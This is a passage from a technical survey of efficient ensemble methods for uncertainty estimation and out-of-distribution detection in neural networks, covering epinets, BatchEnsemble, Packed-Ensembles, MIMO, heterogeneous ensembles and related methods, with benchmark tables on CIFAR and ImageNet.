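| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC, scenes | AUROC, textures | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.068 | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.840 |
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 0.758 | 0.036 | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
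| Ten heads, repulsion on training images | 0.783 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.458 |
| Ten heads, repulsion on Tiny ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.041 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.612 | 0.017 | 0.777 | 0.839 | 0.823 |

Repulsion on the training images ruined OOD detection because it made the heads' predictions differ on familiar inputs. Repulsion on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from other classes, gave better detection than the deep ensemble on all three OOD test sets. The deep ensemble still had much better NLL and calibration and was 2.8 points more accurate.

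The repelled heads had two advantages in this comparison. They trained with unfamiliar photographs that the deep ensemble never saw. Steger and colleagues also scored the deep ensemble by mutual information, although Schweighofer and colleagues found that total entropy usually detects OOD inputs better. If no suitable photographs are available, one can cut up the training images and shuffle the pieces. On CIFAR-100, using these shuffled images also improved texture detection, but on CIFAR-10 it made detection of several kinds of image worse than with no repulsion.

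The frozen features limit what repulsion can do. Repelling the heads on Tiny ImageNet hardly helped them detect Tiny ImageNet itself (0.826 against 0.825 without repulsion). In another test, the heads were repelled on training images from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and then had to distinguish EMNIST characters from ambiguous digits. The AUROC was 0.981 with a ResNet-18 trunk but 0.871 with LeNet, a much older and smaller design.

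### Epinets

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, replace the separate heads with one small network, the epinet, that produces as many members as needed. It takes the trunk's features and a random vector $z$, and its output is added to the base network's logits $\mu(x)$:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(x, z)$$

Each value of $z$ gives one ensemble member. $\sigma^L$ learns from the data, while the prior network, $\sigma^P$, keeps its random starting weights. Each training step draws several values of $z$ and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The epinet's gradients do not change the trunk.

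The prior network keeps the members from becoming identical. Suppose every training input has the features (1, 0), the correct output is 0, and the prior adds $z(\phi_1+\phi_2)$, where $z$ differs between members. The learned part can cancel the prior on the training data by adding $-z\phi_1$. On a new input with features (1, 3), the total is $3z$, so the members disagree. Weight decay does not remove this disagreement, because it applies only to the learned part.

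For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the dimension of $z$ grows. The loss in this case also has a single minimum, so members can differ even under a convex loss if they are trained on different problems. The proof requires random noise in the training targets, but their image experiments omit this noise.

The ImageNet experiment added an epinet to a frozen ResNet and trained the epinet for 9 epochs, compared with 90 for the ResNet. Part of the prior was a set of tiny convolutional networks that took the image itself as input. This version can therefore give different uncertainties to two images with the same features, which ordinary heads cannot do. The whole model had fewer parameters than two ResNets, and running the epinet for 1,000 values of $z$ took less than half the total computation.

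The epinet barely changed the error rate or the NLL for single images, but it beat an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s by a wide margin on joint predictions. The joint test draws ten times from a pair of images and scores the probability given to all ten labels together, which separates disagreement among ensemble members from ambiguity in the image. If all ten draws are the same image, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.5 each time has a loss of 6.9. An ensemble in which half the members are certain of the true class and half are certain of another has a loss of 0.69.

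Repeating the same image is an unusual test, but Osband and colleagues got similar results with randomly cropped and flipped copies. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also found that epinets made much better joint predictions than an ensemble on shifted data. Neither result establishes that an epinet's disagreement is a better OOD score than a deep ensemble's.

### Penalising correlated heads

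Making the heads' weight vectors perpendicular does not guarantee different predictions. If two features are always equal, a head that uses only the first and a head that uses only the second have perpendicular weights and identical outputs. On CIFAR-10, Gillis and Spadon found that a penalty on similar weights made the heads' weight vectors nearly perpendicular, yet with ten members the variance between predictions was only 0.00005, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble.

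Their Covariance Last-Layer Ensemble acts on the heads' activations instead. Each head first maps the features to a short vector of $D$ numbers and then computes its logits from that vector. For a batch of $N$ inputs, let $Z$ contain the centred vectors of all $M$ heads side by side. The training loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{MD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I\right\rVert_F^2$$

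which is the sum of squared differences between the covariance matrix of the activations and the identity matrix $I$, divided by $MD$. The penalty is zero when every activation has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. A prediction still needs only one pass through the trunk.

The results below are for a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. The other five classes serve as similar OOD images, and images of house numbers serve as dissimilar ones.

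| Method | Variance between members | ECE | AUROC, other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Ten heads, perpendicular weights | 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Ten heads, covariance penalty | 0.0093 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.0221 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The covariance penalty restored about 40% of the deep ensemble's variance and improved calibration, but OOD detection got worse. Added disagreement helps OOD detection only if it is larger on unfamiliar inputs.

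On a frozen ResNet-18 with better features, the penalty did help. Compared with perpendicular weights, it raised the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858 on similar images and from 0.892 to 0.912 on dissimilar ones, and it lowered ECE from 0.044 to 0.008. But the ResNet's own highest softmax probability, which needs no extra heads, scored 0.859 and 0.909, so the heads added almost nothing to OOD detection. Raising the penalty's strength $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the two AUROCs to 0.765 and 0.833. Gillis and Spadon did not run a deep ensemble in this test.

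### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

Other methods also run the trunk once, but measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It also limits how much each layer can stretch distances and uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, to help keep different inputs apart.

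These methods do not need heads that disagree, but feature collapse affects them just as much. Steger and colleagues tested how well methods separate ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images. DDU had an AUROC of 0.9996 with a ResNet-18 trunk and 0.831 with LeNet. Repelled heads depended less on the trunk, scoring 0.996 with ResNet-18 and 0.927 with LeNet.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, but the CIFAR-100 results are mixed. SNGP detected textures better than the deep ensemble (0.967 against 0.839) but house numbers worse (0.740 against 0.823). Its ECE was 0.095, worse than an ordinary network's 0.068. DDU recognised random noise almost perfectly but scored only 0.541 on Tiny ImageNet, close to chance. In the ImageNet tests of joint prediction, SNGP did worse than a ten-member ensemble.

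In Gillis and Spadon's ResNet-18 comparison, the best results came from a simpler distance, measured from an input's features to those of the 50th-nearest training example. Its AUROCs were 0.887 on similar images and 0.934 on dissimilar ones, higher than those of every last-layer ensemble they tried. This method requires storing the features of all 50,000 training images and searching them for each prediction. It also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so it can flag an unfamiliar input but cannot correct an overconfident prediction.

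## Fitting several members into one network

Sub-ensembles repeat complete layers for each member. Implicit ensembles instead rescale one network's weights differently for each member or give each member a different selection of the network's parts. Members can then differ at every depth, including in the early layers that members of a sub-ensemble would share. These methods can save storage, arithmetic or running time, but a method that saves one often doesn't save the others.

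### BatchEnsemble

In *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020), all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and each member adds two short vectors of its own. For a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, member $i$ uses the weights

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, $r_i$ contains $m$ numbers and $s_i$ contains $n$. The weight from input $a$ to output $b$ is therefore multiplied by $r_{i,a}\,s_{i,b}$. For example, if $W$ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the vectors $r = (1, 2)$ and $s = (1, -1)$ give a member with the rows (1, −2) and (6, −8). The matrix of multipliers has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

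The layer needs $mn + M(m+n)$ parameters, compared with $Mmn$ for $M$ separate layers. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and four members, the vectors add 1.6% to the 262,144 shared weights. In Wen and colleagues' ResNet-32, four members added about 10%.

The program never has to build $W_i$. It multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, multiplies the results by $s_i$ and then applies the activation function $\phi$:

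$$y = \phi\big((W^\top (x \circ r_i)) \circ s_i\big)$$

All the members can run in a single pass over a batch that repeats each input $M$ times. The arithmetic still grows with $M$, because each member has different activations to multiply by $W$. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage et al., 2022) reports 5.19 billion multiply-adds for four BatchEnsemble members on a ResNet-50, the same as for four separate networks.

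Wen and colleagues report that BatchEnsemble runs three times as fast as separate networks at test time. This speed-up is plausible if one network leaves much of the processor idle, but it does not always happen. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) timed ResNet-50 ensembles on a modern graphics processor with batches of 128 images. BatchEnsemble processed 1,516 images per second, while a deep ensemble processed 3,156. BatchEnsemble needed less storage, 96 megabytes compared with 379.

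Wen and colleagues start the vectors as random patterns of +1 and −1, so members begin with very different weights. They also divide each training batch into $M$ parts and train each member on one part. Because each member then sees fewer examples, they trained for 375 epochs, compared with 250 for a single network. Their results for four members were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
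|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.3% | 0.033 | 78.3% | 0.093 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7% | 0.029 | 78.9% | 0.090 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.9% | 0.024 | 80.3% | 0.089 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.3% | 0.023 | 81.0% | 0.068 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. It achieved nearly all of the calibration gain on CIFAR-10 but only about a sixth on CIFAR-100.

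### A test of BatchEnsemble's diversity

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, asked whether BatchEnsemble's members disagree. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members per ensemble, and averaged the results over five seeds. They evaluated the ensembles on the ordinary test images, heavily corrupted versions of those images, and photographs of house numbers. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information defined earlier.

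| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Divergence, test images | Divergence, corrupted images | Divergence, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

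BatchEnsemble was close to the single network on every measure of performance. Its members diverged about one eighteenth as much as the deep ensemble's on ordinary images and less than one twenty-fifth as much on house numbers, where disagreement would be most useful. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.888, compared with 0.893 for the single network and 0.924 for the deep ensemble.

In a second experiment, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and compared the members directly. BatchEnsemble's members gave nearly identical predictions on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images, and their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the shared gradient, which overwhelms the small differences between members.

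The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the low diversity. In BatchEnsemble, the ratios between two members' corresponding weights must form a rank-one matrix, and almost no pairs of weight matrices meet this condition. The weights BatchEnsemble can reach therefore have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can reach. This does not prove that the members must be similar, since two points on a line can be arbitrarily far apart even though the line has measure zero in a plane. The evidence for low diversity comes from the experiments.

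A reasonable reply to those experiments, which Zamyatin and colleagues raise themselves, is that the original work got better results using a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters, trained up to five times as long. They attribute much of the improvement to the networks' greater capacity. Capacity alone cannot explain the 2-point gain on CIFAR-100, however, because the single network in that comparison had the same width. Longer training could explain some of the gain, but the dropout model also trained for 375 epochs and gained only 0.6 points.

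In the original work, Wen and colleagues did analyse how much the members' functions differ, although Zamyatin and colleagues say they did not. They measured the share of test images on which members disagreed, adjusted for the error rate. On this measure, BatchEnsemble came between dropout and the deep ensemble when trained on all of CIFAR-10, and close to the deep ensemble when trained on half of it or less. With 10% of the data, its accuracy was 76.75%, compared with 76.77% for the deep ensemble and 69.37% for one network.

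The starting vectors may matter as much as the size. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which they say follows the original code. In a large layer, two members' weights then start with an expected cosine similarity of $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$, while random signs would give about 0. They also trained every member on every example, which removes another source of difference. Training this way took 61 minutes, not much less than the 75 for a deep ensemble. Nobody has yet repeated the divergence measurements with random signs, wide networks and long training, so the results show that BatchEnsemble can collapse into a single model but not that it always does.

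### Different weights, same function

Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its function, and rescaling a unit can do the same. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It contributes $6x$ to the next layer for a positive input $x$ and nothing for a negative input. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 leaves its contribution the same for every input.

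BatchEnsemble's vectors can produce this kind of difference. If a member's $s$ doubles a unit's output in one layer and its $r$ halves the same unit's contribution in the next, the changes cancel. Batch normalisation rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance, so if each member has its own normalisation statistics, doubling a feature just before this step also has no effect on what comes after it.

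Weights can also differ in ways that affect only untested inputs, or that change the predicted probabilities but not the predicted label. A comparison of weights therefore needs a comparison of predictions as well, as in the digit experiment. The weights in that experiment had also converged, so cancelling factors did not cause the agreement in predictions.

### Members that differ only in normalisation

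After standardising the features, a normalisation layer usually multiplies each one by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. FiLM-Ensemble, a method from 2022, gives each member its own scales and shifts and shares the rest of the network. Suteu and Şerban's version, σN-Ens, removes the shifts when the network is trained from scratch and uses the sigmoid function to keep each scale between 0 and 1. The scale then indicates how much a member relies on a feature. Each member also has its own output layer.

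All members learn the same task from the same data, so the ordinary loss does not push them apart. Suteu and Şerban add a penalty for each feature. If $z_m$ is member $m$'s scale for it, the members' shares of that feature are

$$p_m = \frac{e^{z_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

and the penalty is proportional to $\sum_m \ln p_m$. This sum is highest when the shares are equal, so minimising it makes them unequal. With four members, equal shares give −5.5, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give −7.3. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes strongly towards one owner per feature, and a high one hardly pushes at all.

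In this design, differences in weights correlate with differences in predictions. When Suteu and Şerban varied $\tau$ on CIFAR-100, the similarity between the members' scales had a correlation of at least 0.83 in absolute value with the Jensen gap, the gain from averaging. This is probably because the members share the next layer's weights, so a member that scales down a feature cannot easily restore it later. The correlation is across settings of one method, so it does not justify comparing weights between methods.

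Because members can reweight features but not learn different ones, the ensemble misses some of the uncertainty. If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $\phi$ for the scales, an ensemble that varied both would have a mutual information of

$$I(Y;\theta,\phi) = I(Y;\theta) + I(Y;\phi \mid \theta)$$

σN-Ens estimates only the second term, and only for the one $\theta$ it trained. The first term is the counterpart of the variance between trunks that a sub-ensemble misses. Suteu and Şerban predict that this will matter little for corrupted images, whose features the network still recognises, and more for unfamiliar ones.

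In tests with pretrained image transformers, calibration also mostly improved, but detection of unfamiliar inputs did not. On ImageNet, a network with four members had an ECE of 0.011, compared with 0.041 for an ordinary network and 0.013 for a deep ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained weights. But its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training classes was 0.780, below the ordinary network's 0.790 and the deep ensemble's 0.802. For a text sentiment classifier, however, AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.754, slightly above the deep ensemble's 0.748.

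The method can also convert a trained network. The program chooses the scales so that the features passed to the output layer start out unchanged, attaches new output layers, and fine-tunes for 25 epochs. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, this lowered ECE from 0.089 to 0.019 and NLL from 0.905 to 0.788. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.5%, and the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.779 to 0.760. The comparison does not include a temperature-scaled single network, which might have achieved much of the calibration improvement with far less work.

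σN-Ens stores barely more than one network, but runs at the speed of a deep ensemble (3,178 images per second against 3,156). Training all four members together needed about three times as much memory as training one network at a time.

### Monte Carlo dropout and fixed masks

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on for predictions too. It runs the same input through the network several times with different random masks and treats each output as one member's prediction. All members share one set of weights. Training takes the same amount of computation as for an ordinary network with dropout, but predicting with ten members requires ten forward passes.

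The spread between members depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose a unit with output 1 has a weight of 2, and dropout removes it with probability 0.1. To keep the average unchanged, the program divides the surviving outputs by 0.9. The variance of the unit's contribution is then

$$2^2 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.44$$

If more data confirm that 2 is the right weight, epistemic uncertainty should fall, but the variance stays at 0.44. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that their dropout members disagreed equally often after training on 100%, 50% and 20% of CIFAR-10. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the dropout rate controls both regularisation and the size of the uncertainty estimate, so a rate that suits one may not suit the other.

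In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, dropout created far more disagreement than BatchEnsemble and improved NLL and calibration. It did not improve the detection of house numbers, where its AUROC was 0.884. The detection score was the highest averaged probability, so the experiment does not test how well disagreement would have detected them.

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces dropout's random masks with a fixed set, one per member, used throughout training and prediction. The designer chooses the number of masks, how many units each keeps and how much they overlap. In a layer of eight units, for example, one mask might keep units 1 to 6 and another units 3 to 8, so the two members share four units. If the masks instead kept units 1 to 4 and 5 to 8 in every layer, the members would be separate smaller networks. A very large number of overlapping masks approximates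 Monte Carlo dropout.

The method therefore covers a range from dropout to a deep ensemble, but reducing the overlap between masks leaves each member with a smaller share of a given network. The original paper reports uncertainty estimates as good as those of deep ensembles. Laurent and colleagues found this partly true for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the method's ECE was similar to the deep ensemble's (0.009 against 0.008) but its NLL was worse (0.188 against 0.156). With four masks, their implementation needed as many operations as four full networks.

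### Packed-Ensembles

Packed-Ensembles uses smaller members and keeps them fully separate. A convolutional layer normally connects every output channel (one feature computed across the image) to every input channel. Laurent and colleagues use grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into groups and allow connections only within a group. Each member has its own group throughout the network, so the members share only the input image. They form a deep ensemble of narrow networks that a graphics processor can run in a single pass.

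To compensate for the division, the designer multiplies the layer's width by a factor $\alpha$. The members' own connections can also be split into $\gamma$ subgroups. For $C$ input channels, $C'$ output channels and filters of $k \times k$ pixels, a layer has

$$M \times \frac{\alpha C}{M} \times \frac{\alpha C'}{M} \times \frac{k^2}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\,C C' k^2$$

parameters. Four members with $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ need exactly as many as one ordinary network, and each member is half as wide as the original. Setting $\alpha = 4$ would restore full-width members and the size of a deep ensemble.

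This works well if half a network is enough for the task. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, four packed members slightly outperformed four complete networks in accuracy and NLL while using 16% of the parameters. With the smaller ResNet-18, the packed members were less accurate than the complete networks (76.4% against 78.2%), which Laurent and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity.

Suteu and Şerban increased the number of members on the ResNet-50 and found the same limit. Accuracy was 81.2% with four packed members, 79.5% with eight and 74.9% with 16. If $\alpha$ stays at 2, each of the 16 has only an eighth of the original width. The accuracy of σN-Ens, whose members can all use every feature, rose from 80.8% to 81.6% over the same range. Yet the packed members' AUROC for house numbers rose slightly as their accuracy fell, from 0.823 to 0.842, so separate weak networks can still disagree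 in ways that help detect unfamiliar images.

On ImageNet, a packed ResNet-50 was better than a deep ensemble at detecting photographs of textures as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.882 against 0.834, but it was less accurate, at 77.9% against 79.2%. The out-of-distribution comparison used mutual information for both methods because it had worked best for Packed-Ensembles in early tests. Total entropy often works better for deep ensembles, so the gap might have been smaller if each method had used its best score.

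### Several inputs and outputs

MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, separates members without assigning them parts of the network. During training, the network receives several different images at once, stacked as extra input channels, and has one output layer to predict each image's label. The other images contain no information about that label, so the network predicts better if it keeps the calculations separate. At test time, MIMO puts the same image in every position and averages the outputs.

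*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020), which introduced MIMO, found that the members separate into subnetworks that behave as if trained independently, even though they share the hidden layers. Only the first and last layers grow, so a prediction takes about as long as with an ordinary network. Because the subnetworks must all fit in one network, MIMO too depends on spare capacity.

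The evidence on how well MIMO works is inconsistent. In figures that *NeuroTrails* takes from the original MIMO paper, using three members on a wide residual network raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0% and lowered NLL from 0.875 to 0.690. In Laurent and colleagues' results, MIMO with four members on the same type of network had an accuracy of 80.2% and an NLL of 0.822.

The difference may be explained by the training setting $\rho$, which in the original method is the probability that all positions receive the same image during training. Some repetition helps when the network has limited capacity, and the original ImageNet model used 0.6. Laurent and colleagues list $\rho = 1$ for their version. If the symbol means the same there, the members always received the same image, so training did not require them to become different from one another.

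### Sparse members

Several sparse networks can fit into the computation of one ordinary network. Liu and colleagues (2022) built whole ensembles with dynamic sparse training, which removes and adds connections as the network trains. NeuroTrails uses the same method in its trunk and heads. In their DST version, Liu and colleagues train each member separately with its own starting connections. Their EDST version takes several members from one training run, making large changes to the network's connections before training the next member.

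NeuroTrails lists results for DST and EDST ensembles of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Three DST members, which are separate sparse networks with 20% of the connections each, needed 1.01 times the operations of one ordinary network for both training and prediction. They had the best NLL in that comparison, matched the full ensemble's accuracy of 83.3%, and had a better ECE (0.018 against 0.042). Seven EDST members with 10% of the connections each needed only 0.57 times the training operations of one network and reached 82.6% accuracy, with an NLL of 0.653.

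ImageNet results were less favourable. Two DST members were more accurate than four ordinary networks (78.3% against 77.5%), but their NLL was worse (0.914 against 0.877), and their ECE was worse than a single network's (0.060 against 0.039). As with NeuroTrails, the reduction in operations may not bring an equal reduction in time.

### Early exits and alternative layers

A network can also produce several predictions in one pass if it has output layers at different depths, called early exits. Kushibar and colleagues (2022) use the variance between the exits as an uncertainty estimate. Deeper members reuse the blocks of shallower ones, so the only extra computation is for the output layers.

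Depth uncertainty networks put this on a probabilistic footing. They treat the right depth $d$ as unknown, learn a probability $q(d)$ for each, and average the predictions accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} q(d)\, p(y \mid x, d)$$

If the exits after blocks 3, 4 and 5 give a class probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and their weights $q$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weighted average is 0.83. Disagreement between exits is an ambiguous sign of uncertainty, since an early exit may be wrong only because it has too few layers to process the image. The exits also share any error made in the first blocks.

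Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, keep the depth fixed and train $K$ alternative versions of each layer. (Kushibar and colleagues use the same name for their early-exit method.) Each member uses one version of every layer, so a network with $N$ layers has $K^N$ possible members. Three versions of each of three layers take as much storage as three networks but give 27 members. Training samples a few combinations at a time and averages their outputs. A sub-ensemble is the special case with one version of each early layer and several of each later one.

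Members that use the same versions of the early layers can share the outputs of those layers. Running all 27 members separately takes 81 layer evaluations. Sharing reduces this to 39, with 3 for the first layer, 9 for the second and 27 for the third. It saves more when the early layers take up more of the computation. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis measured speed-ups of up to 19 times for a four-layer image classifier.

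The uncertainty estimates were tested on synthetic regression problems, with a Gaussian process as the correct answer. With five versions of each layer, the best results came from using 36 of the 125 possible combinations. Twenty combinations still scored twice as well as a deep ensemble of 30 networks and used a sixth of the memory.

However, they chose the combinations by comparing each candidate's uncertainty with the correct uncertainty on validation data, which is not available in real problems. They did not do this for the deep ensemble. Every version of a layer also has to work with every version of the next, which may limit how different the versions can become in larger networks.

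### One benchmark for several methods

Laurent and colleagues tested several of these methods with the same code, and Suteu and Şerban added FiLM-Ensemble and σN-Ens under the same protocol. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 and four members. AUROC measures how well each method detects house numbers. Suteu and Şerban measured the speeds.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC | Parameters (millions) | Images per second |
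|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.3% | 0.905 | 0.089 | 0.779 | 23.7 | 12,622 |
| BatchEnsemble | 66.6% | 1.788 | 0.182 | 0.746 | 23.8 | 1,516 |
| MIMO | 79.0% | 0.876 | 0.079 | 0.769 | 24.3 | 12,536 |
| Masksembles | 78.5% | 0.832 | 0.046 | 0.819 | 23.8 | 1,418 |
| FiLM-Ensemble | 80.6% | 0.733 | 0.029 | 0.813 | 23.9 | – |
| σN-Ens | 80.8% | 0.701 | 0.016 | 0.807 | 24.4 | 3,178 |
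| Packed-Ensembles | 81.2% | 0.703 | 0.020 | 0.817 | 15.6 | 6,368 |
| Deep ensemble | 80.9% | 0.713 | 0.026 | 0.808 | 94.8 | 3,156 |

Packed-Ensembles matched the deep ensemble here with about a sixth of its parameters, and σN-Ens did so with about a quarter. Only Packed-Ensembles was also faster than the deep ensemble, at about twice its speed. It ran at half the speed of a single network, despite needing fewer operations. MIMO was as fast as a single network but improved on it only slightly. The AUROC differences among the five best methods are too small to rank them, since the AUROC of three packed ensembles trained with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.019.

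BatchEnsemble's accuracy of 66.6% is far below that of an ordinary network, so its training probably went wrong. On the same benchmark, BatchEnsemble reaches 82.3% with a wide residual network, compared with 81.2% for a single network.

Other rankings change on the wide network. σN-Ens had the best accuracy (84.4%), NLL (0.584) and AUROC (0.826). Packed-Ensembles were nearly as accurate (83.9%), but their AUROC was 0.732. Masksembles fell to 74.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.600. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, Packed-Ensembles had the highest AUROC (0.965), and σN-Ens (0.929) was slightly worse than the single network (0.932).

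Some of these reversals may come from the training runs. Suteu and Şerban found that the original wide-network results for the single network and the deep ensemble were anomalous, so they retrained both. The deep ensemble's NLL on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.903 to 0.602 and its ECE from 0.229 to 0.033. They did not retrain BatchEnsemble, MIMO, Masksembles or Packed-Ensembles, and copied the figures for those methods from the original paper.

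## Combining different architectures

The ensembles described so far vary the seeds, masks or later layers of a single architecture, so their members share any errors the architecture causes. A heterogeneous ensemble can reveal these errors if its members' architectures fail on different inputs.

### Why architectures err differently

An architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. A convolutional network applies small filters at every position in an image, so it builds its predictions from local patterns. A transformer can compare distant parts of an image in its first layer. Both may fit the training images equally well and still make different predictions for a new image.

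Training data rarely determine which architecture is right, so the architecture is uncertain in the same way as the weights. If $a$ is the architecture and $\theta$ the weights learned for it, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y;a,\theta) = I(Y;a) + I(Y;\theta \mid a)$$

A deep ensemble estimates only the second term, and only for the one architecture it uses. It misses the first term, much as a sub-ensemble misses the disagreement between trunks. The first term is hard to define precisely because there is no agreed list of plausible architectures, so its size depends on which ones the designer considers.

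In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) tested whether architecture affects predictions more than the seed does. They trained five randomly chosen architectures on CIFAR-10 with 20 seeds each, then plotted the networks so that those with similar predictions lay close together. The networks clustered by architecture. In ensembles of 30, members with different architectures disagreed at a rate equal to 94.6% of their average error rate, compared with 76.7% for a deep ensemble.

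Small changes to an architecture do not have this effect. When Zaidi and colleagues changed one randomly chosen element of an architecture, such as a single operation, the new network's predictions and error rate stayed close to those of the original.

### How different the training must be

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared architecture with other sources of difference between models. They paired each of 82 image classifiers with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. In the main comparison, every model had an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, so no pair did well just because one member was much stronger.

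For each pair of models, they measured the share of images that exactly one model classified correctly. This share was lowest when the models differed only in their starting weights. It was higher when the models differed in hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), and it rose further with a different architecture, then a different training objective, then a different dataset. The categories overlap, since a new architecture often needs new hyperparameters too, so the order does not isolate the effect of each change.

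Such differences improve accuracy only if the ensemble usually sides with the model that is right. Let $\bar a$ be the two models' average accuracy, $e$ the share of images that exactly one gets right, and $c$ the share of those images that the ensemble gets right. Both models are right on $\bar a - e/2$ of the images, so the ensemble's accuracy is approximately

$$\bar a - \frac{e}{2} + ce = \bar a + e\left(c - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

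(This leaves out the occasional image that the average gets right when both models are wrong.) If $c$ is one half, the ensemble is no better than its average member, however often the two models differ. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that $e$ and $c$ both rose as the training methods became less alike, because each model tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right.

The largest gain came from pairing the ResNet-50, which was 76.5% accurate, with ALIGN, a model trained to match images with captions, which was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%. By the formula, the gain would be about this large if, for example, exactly one model were right on a quarter of the images and the ensemble got 80% of those right.

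Models trained on different datasets also specialised in different subjects. CLIP, another model trained on captions, did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Pairs of models with different architectures specialised more than pairs with different seeds, but not in particular classes.

In another test, the researchers pooled the features of two networks and selected the least redundant ones first. To reach 76% accuracy, they needed an average of 2,304 features if the networks differed only in their starting weights, 2,057 if they differed in hyperparameters, 1,392 if they differed in architecture and 512 if they differed in training data. Changing the architecture therefore added considerably more new information than changing the hyperparameters, but much less than changing the training data.

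Even a much less accurate model can improve an ensemble if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% raised accuracy to 77.7%.

These results are limited evidence for mixing architectures. The biggest gains came partly from extra data, because ALIGN and CLIP were trained on large image collections that were not used to train the ResNet-50. Someone with a fixed dataset should expect the smaller gains from changing the architecture or objective. The study also measured only accuracy and did not test calibration or OOD detection.

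Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to apply temperature scaling to every model to get the best ensembles. When two models disagree, the averaged prediction usually follows the more confident one, so an overconfident model has too much influence. This is probably a greater problem in heterogeneous ensembles, because networks that differ only in their random seeds tend to be overconfident to a similar degree.

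### Neural Ensemble Search

Choosing architectures at random can produce weak members, while optimising each one separately can produce several that are nearly the same. Neural Ensemble Search (NES), the method that Zaidi and colleagues propose, chooses members by how well they work together:

1. Train a pool of networks with different architectures, each independently of the others.
2. Start with an empty ensemble and add the network that gives the lowest validation loss.
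3. Add whichever remaining network lowers the ensemble's validation loss most, and repeat until there are $M$ members.

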